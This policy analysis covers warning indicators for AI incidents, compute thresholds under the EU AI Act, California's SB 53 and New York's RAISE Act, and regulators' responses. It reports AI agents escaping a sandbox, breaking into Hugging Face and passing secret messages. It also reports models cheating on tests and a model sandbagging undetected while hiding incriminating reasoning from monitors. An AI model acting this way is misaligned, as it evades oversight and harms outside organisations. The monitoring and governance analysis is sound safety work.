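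### Which indicators gave warning

One listed indicator gave warning of the July intrusion, but it triggered the wrong precaution. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in hacking since February, so it knew five months ahead that they might be able to attack real systems. However, the rule for High models required safeguards only before release, not during development, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

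OpenAI's framework also had no threshold for bypassing safety mechanisms. In 2025, OpenAI listed this behaviour among its "research categories", for risks it did not yet know how to measure. A model could therefore show signs of the behaviour without triggering a review.

Such signs had appeared in June, when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests. The July agents went much further for a similar purpose. They ran on a separate, unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so METR's result was evidence about how OpenAI's models tended to behave, not about those agents. A rule requiring a security review after unusual levels of cheating might have led someone to check the test environment. However, that rule is easy to write in hindsight, and models cheat on tests far more often than they break into companies.

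The agents' escape from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, was a much more specific sign. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI was monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

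A replay of a known incident is a weak test, since OpenAI built the system after studying what had happened. In the September incident, which is better evidence, the monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how often the system raises false alarms, though OpenAI warns that similar monitoring on its released models will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

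The company also turned the July incident into a test for later models. It took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and added decoy targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a clear improvement on one known problem, but weaker evidence about other routes, such as the DNS fault that a model in training exploited in September.

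These alarms may become less reliable as models improve. Many of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it did so without being caught. OpenAI found this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected restrictions more than its predecessor did. But a model that can underperform undetected could also deliberately score below a capability threshold, which would weaken both the alarms and the thresholds.

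The warning signs in 2026 were also scattered across organizations. METR had the cheating results, OpenAI had the agents' records, Hugging Face had the evidence of the break-in, and Anthropic was finding that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The former agency head writing in the Oman Observer proposes a federal council in which AI companies and security officials would examine incidents and near misses together every week. Like the Watch Committee, the council would meet whether or not a threshold had been crossed. Its assessment would go to one White House official, who would decide what to do next.

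## Review triggers in AI law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own thresholds, which a company can't do with thresholds set in law. But lawmakers have been wary of writing capability thresholds into statutes. The EU, California and New York instead mainly use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to decide which developers to supervise.

### An indicator made of chips and money

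Training compute is the closest thing in AI to the indicators Patton wanted, because nobody has trained a leading model without a great deal of it. It is also easy to estimate. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

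At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip managed in 2024, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes 69 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A developer has to plan a run of that size well ahead, so a compute threshold can give more notice than a test of the finished model. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the EU AI Act's recitals (its introductory explanations), developers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the Act's compute threshold.

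But compute measures only what goes into a model, much as the KGB's computer model measured strength and not intentions.

### Europe's presumption of risk

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text in force, published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers chose that threshold to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

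The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also do the first review itself, by testing the model and assessing its risks. It must reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer can contest the presumption with evidence from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The authority reviewing this evidence can reject the challenge.

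The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as its size, training data and number of users.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. But no test score or amount of compute obliges the AI Office to evaluate a model.

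### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act lets a panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, ask for a review by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead to information requests, an evaluation or the designation of a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

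The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members may not work for a model developer. They can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority must support it, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to take action or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and if the AI Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until that information arrives.

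No indicator reading requires the panel to vote, so the alert depends on persuading a majority. That is a high bar for a step that leads only to another assessment. The Israeli analyst who recognised Hamas's plan in July 2023 might have struggled to persuade 31 members. With the support of a third of the panel, a member working on one of its tasks can take the weaker step of asking the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

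### Trigger points in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has two levels of review. Signatories run light, often automated tests whenever a model reaches a trigger point they chose in advance, such as a period of time, an amount of training compute or access for more users. They also carry out a full risk assessment before release. They must update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

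The code also calls for each signatory to define risk tiers based on what a model can do and to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. These estimates are useful because they give the company time to prepare safeguards. But each company writes its own tiers, as it does in its voluntary safety framework.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European one, and the count includes later fine-tuning. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These larger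 developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them, so the law's strictness depends on how they are worded. A large developer that doesn't follow its published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards in its framework. OpenAI treated the model as having High hacking capability, but replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

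New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and legislature amended it to resemble California's law, though it gives developers less time to report an incident.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer in | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
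| Who reviews the model | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Does a capability finding trigger a duty? | It can lead to designation, or to safeguards under a signatory's own tiers | Only through the developer's own framework | Only through the developer's own framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | From 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

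Most types of incident that must be reported under California law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the break-in may have been reportable only if their secret messages to each other counted as deceiving OpenAI. A rule that requires reports only after people are hurt can help investigators, but it gives little strategic warning.

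### How good a filter compute is

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that regulators can measure it early and verify it externally. Because it is an imperfect proxy, they would use it only as a first filter to decide which models require notification, testing and a risk assessment. The test results should then determine the safeguards.

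Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released seven months earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters. By the formula above, the Llama model used about a fifth as much compute. Better data, further training and tools can all improve a model without adding much to the measured compute.

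The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Hooker's examples mostly show that compute is a poor way to rank models. A first filter doesn't have to rank models, but it must not miss too many dangerous ones, and there is some evidence that a compute threshold could. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's additional training used little compute by comparison.

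Training compute can also fall from one model to the next at the same company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning. A threshold set between those two amounts would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually need larger training runs again.

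### How a fixed threshold erodes

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or roughly threefold. Suppose that a certain dangerous ability first appears in models trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute:

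| Years later | Compute for the same ability, starting at the EU threshold | Starting at California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years the developer needs 27 times less compute (3³). A model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then fall below even the European threshold. With no change in chip prices, the training cost would fall from $140 million to about $5 million, which many more groups could afford.

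The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 6 to about 150 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved more slowly. If so, small models will fall below the threshold more slowly than the table implies.

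Growth in spending has the opposite effect. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a few had reached that level when EU lawmakers agreed on the number. A single number can't serve two purposes for long if it has to rise to pick out the most advanced models of the day and fall to catch everything above a fixed level of danger. Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the field, such as a top percentile of each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. That would work like the nuclear regulator's line between green and white, which picks out unusual plants, but it would still let smaller models reach a fixed level of ability without crossing the threshold.

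For those models, the Commission's power to designate is more useful than a new number.

### Changing the number

The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as example reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise it. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

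In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's threshold is also written into the statute. At a threefold yearly gain, a new threshold that takes a legislature a year to agree on will be three times too high when it passes.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. In one group of requests, it asked developers of advanced models about security, external testing and monitoring.

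More specific questions followed because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists a special meeting on 9 October about the incidents. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that panel members then contributed questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment and about what the companies had changed since. It does not mention a qualified alert.

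Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Like the World Health Organization with Wuhan, the Commission could at least ask questions without waiting for a formal report.

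It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it exempts models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the law does little to regulate a dangerous test until it has gone wrong, even though the Commission may have learned about the model months earlier through the compute threshold.

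In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The European Commission has not announced an evaluation of its own. It is still asking experts how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and plans a workshop on this for January 2027, according to its *Call for participants*. The questions include who is qualified, how much access evaluators need, and how their reports should treat passages a company has redacted, a problem METR faced at Anthropic. From January 2027, California's emergency office is due to publish anonymised summaries of incident reports.
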